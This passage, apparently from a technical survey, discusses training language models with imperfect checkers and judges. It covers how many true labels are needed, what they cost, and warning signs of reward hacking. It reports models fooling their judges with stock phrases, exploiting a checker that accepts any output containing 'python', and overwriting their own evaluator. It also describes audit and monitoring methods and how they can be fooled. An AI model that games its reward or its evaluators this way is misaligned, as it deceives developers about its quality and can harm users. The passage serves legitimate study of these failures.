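Subtracting the judge's average error of 0.74 from every reward does not repair the reward, because GRPO already subtracts the group's mean and the advantages stay the same. Some methods use measured error rates to correct the update after this step. Gupta and Joshi report that with real checkers these methods improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. One of the methods failed when the wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates. Correcting such mistakes requires true rewards for at least some of the policy's outputs.

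In their arithmetic experiments, Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checkers with a faultless one on some training steps. When they used the faultless checker on every tenth step, policies that would have stopped improving continued to improve, though more slowly than when it was used on every step. When the faulty checker accepted any output containing "python", the same schedule only slightly delayed a collapse in accuracy. Preventing the collapse required the faultless checker on every second step.

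In most cases the policy kept its trick and learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted nearly every output, so the policy learned nothing from the steps it scored. At that stage, a run with true rewards on every tenth step resembles a run a tenth as long with true rewards only. Both runs use the same number of real checks, and the extra steps bring little benefit.

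*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* reports that a much smaller share of real outcome checks was enough. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to solve GSM8K problems while acting as its own judge. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that it answered "Yes" when asked whether a solution was correct. In long runs, accuracy collapsed as the model learned to fool the judge with stock phrases, such as the claim that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Averaging the scores of four different models did not prevent the collapse. When the researchers added the correct answer to 10% of the judge's prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

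The researchers suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. The form of the reward may also explain why so few known answers were enough. The reward is the log of the probability the judge gives that a solution is correct. If the judge sees the correct answer and gives a wrong solution a probability of 0.1%, the reward is log 0.001, or −6.9, while a correct solution given 99% gets −0.01. Without the correct answer, a mistaken judge might give one solution 99% and another 95%, so their rewards differ by only 0.04. Because this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the question with a known answer would have about 170 times as much influence on the update, and 1% of the questions could outweigh all the others. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which would remove much of this advantage.

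### Buying labels where they matter

Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan bought true labels for 20% of the training questions and used the policy's most common answer as the label for others. Their method chooses which labels to buy by estimating how much a true label would change the update. Let A be the advantages under the true label and Ã those under the majority answer. The size of the correction is

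s = ‖A − Ã‖ = √(Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ãᵢ)²)

Suppose the policy is asked for the number of divisors of 360 and answers 18, 18, 18 and 24. Using the majority answer as the label rewards the three wrong outputs and penalizes the correct one, 24, so s is 4, the maximum for a group of four. If the answers are 18, 18, 18 and 20, all four are wrong, so the true label gives zero advantages and s is 2. If the majority is right, s is 0 and obtaining the true label would be a waste.

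The developer can't calculate s without the true label, so two small networks predict it from data such as the spread and length of the answers. One estimates whether the majority answer is right, and the other estimates s for the questions where it is probably wrong. The method keeps the most reliable majority answers, obtains true labels for the questions with the highest estimated s, and drops the remaining questions. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, with the share of the gain from full labelling in brackets.

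| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 (70%) | 32.0 (66%) | 36.5 (58%) |
| 20% true labels, chosen at random | 22.9 (68%) | 32.2 (66%) | 35.5 (52%) |
| 20% true labels, targeted | 25.7 (91%) | 37.1 (85%) | 43.6 (95%) |
| All true labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

True labels for randomly chosen questions brought no clear benefit over using no true labels, because the policy was still trained on wrong majority answers for the remaining questions. Training on those true labels alone worked better than adding majority answers for all the other questions. Much of the benefit therefore comes from dropping bad labels as well as adding good ones. With targeted labels for 40% of the questions, the smallest model performed as well as it did with labels for all of them. Wang and colleagues define success by the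 best checkpoint of a run, and a developer would need more labels to find that checkpoint.

In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) also started with true labels for 20% of the questions. They trained a small network to predict the other rewards from similar questions, the policy's reasoning and its answers. They report that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 97.3% of its score under full labelling. But this percentage compares final scores, not gains from training, and a simpler method did almost as well.

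| Source of the rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| True labels for 20%, other questions unused | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| The same, plus a fine-tuned language model's verdicts on the rest | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| The same, plus the small network's predictions on the rest | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True labels for all questions | 70.5 | 79.1 |

Training on the labelled fifth alone gave the larger model 95.6% of the full score. The small network recovered 39% of the remaining difference for the larger model and 69% for the smaller one. The language model in the second row is the closest equivalent to a judge. Its verdicts added almost nothing, even though Luo and colleagues had fine-tuned it on the same true labels.

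Most of the smaller model's gain may have little to do with the accuracy of the network's predictions. When the researchers flipped half of those predictions at random, which removes all information about correctness, the model lost only 1 of the 5.4 points it had gained over using the labelled questions alone. Random rewards have also improved Qwen models in other experiments.

### Why the shares differ so much

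The required share ranges from 1% to 50% partly because these studies pursued different goals. The 1% figure comes from preventing a collapse in a model that had already learned the task, where a few checks can be enough to discourage a single unwanted behaviour. Wang and colleagues wanted to match full labelling, which requires many more checks because the policy has to be taught thousands of answers it doesn't yet know.

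The number of real checks needed also depends on the kind of error. Penalizing a stock phrase on a few questions makes it less likely on others, but a true label for one question does little to correct a wrong majority answer to another. In the "python" experiment, the error spread to every question but also destroyed the policy's ability to calculate. Using real outcome checks in one training step out of ten was probably too little to restore that ability while the other nine steps were damaging it.

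Only the 1% and 10% results come from training with a language-model judge. The other results used rewards from faulty programs, majority answers or a small prediction network. Both judge results also come from grade-school mathematics, where a known answer determines whether a response is correct. A developer who trains on medical advice or long software tasks can't assume that 1% will be enough.

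Training can also combine real outcome checks with a judge that measures something else. In a further experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, every question had an answer key, so the judge saved no labels. It assessed whether the answer followed from the supplied text, which the key didn't reward. Adding the judge's reward lowered average accuracy on the training tasks from 62.1% to 57.0%, but raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on a separate test where the text contradicts common knowledge.

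### The budget

Let c be the price of an outcome check, j the price of a judge's verdict and f the share of outputs that receive a real check. Checking every output costs c per output. Judging every output and checking a share f costs j + fc, so the saving is

1 − f − j/c

The table assumes that a verdict costs 10 cents.

| Share checked | Check costs $10 | Check costs $1 | Check costs 20 cents |
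|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 89% | 49% |
| 10% | 89% | 80% | 40% |
| 20% | 79% | 70% | 30% |
| 50% | 49% | 40% | 0% |

Checking all 1.2 million outputs at $10 each would cost $12 million. Using a judge with real checks on 1% of the outputs would cost about $240,000, and raising the share to 20% would bring the total to about $2.5 million. Measuring the drift with twelve audits would take 2,400 checks and cost $24,000, much less than correcting it may cost.

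The table doesn't apply directly to answer keys, because one key serves every output for a question. A $10 key used for 16 outputs costs about 63 cents per output. At that price, labelling 20% of the questions saves 64% instead of 79%, and less if training repeats the questions. If each output needs its own check, using true rewards for one question requires 16 checks, because GRPO compares the outputs with one another.

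The formula also does not account for differences in how good the results are. In the Meituan study, the 8-billion-parameter model kept 52% of the gain when 20% of the questions were chosen at random for labeling, and 95% when the same number of labels went to targeted questions. Failed runs, the preparation of the judge and the equipment for running the checks cost extra.

Some outcomes arrive too late to correct the training run. A check that takes a week, for example, would deliver its first results after the five-day run by Liu and colleagues had ended. It could still show that the finished model is bad, but the developer would then have to discard the model or train it again.

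Developers will be tempted to check the outputs whose outcomes are quickest or cheapest to obtain, such as short software tasks. These aren't a random sample, so an audit of them doesn't measure the judge's errors on long tasks. A policy might also learn to be careful only on the kind of task that receives real checks, much as the models studied by Eshuijs and colleagues gave harmful replies mainly to easily pleased users. Adding known answers to the judge's prompts avoided this problem because the policy could not see which questions had them.

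Finally, the formula leaves out damage that nobody detects. If 0.5% of a medical model's outputs are dangerous, a random audit of 200 outputs has a 37% chance of including none of them. Even if an audit of this size finds none, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. A rare error can cost more than the developer saved on checks, depending on what happens to the patient.

### Warning signs without outcome data

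Some signs of reward hacking require no outcome checks. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI propose one for rubric training, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in its instructions. The software then calculates how probable the policy finds each response with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [log p(response | prompt) − log p(response | prompt, rubric)]

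Both logarithms are averages per token. If they are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the policy's output is already close to what it would be with the rubric provided. When the gap stops closing, the policy has probably stopped learning the rubric's criteria.

In all four training runs, this gap closely followed the reference panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked midway through training and then levelled off or fell. With the strong judge, it kept rising to the end. The training reward was highest at or near the last step in every run, so it gave no warning. The gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, but that is a wide margin in a run of about 475 steps. Developers also can't recognize a peak until it has passed.

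The panel applied the same rubrics, so these correlations don't show that the gap tracks real quality. For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the gap improved until the end, yet the panel preferred the untrained model when judging without the rubric. The measure can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric leaves out something important.

Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University used a language-model agent to look for the point at which reward hacking began in CHERRL, their environment with deliberately biased judges. The agent can search the training log, which lists the step, prompt, output and score, and calculate statistics. According to Gupta and Joshi, the agent had no information about the judge but flagged all six runs in which the policy exploited the added bias.

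The test was limited to six runs with one small policy, and features such as praise for the response itself are easy to spot when someone looks for them. Gupta and Joshi describe a harder test with artificial hacks by coding agents. Showing a detector ten records at once raised its macro-F1 from 0.45 to 0.63, but its score on semantic hacks was only between 0 and 0.4.

Developers with access to a model's internal states can also look there for signs of a hack. In another study in the survey, researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with shortcuts and reduced the advantage of outputs that showed it. A model that had learned to overwrite its own evaluator then did so in 24.9% of attempts instead of 99.9%, and its success rate on programming problems rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The researchers tested only one kind of exploit, which they knew about in advance.

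A developer can use these signs to decide when to run an audit. Skipping audits when no signs have appeared is riskier, because an agent that reads logs is also a language model and may accept the same tricks as the judge. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, accepted invented usage policies.
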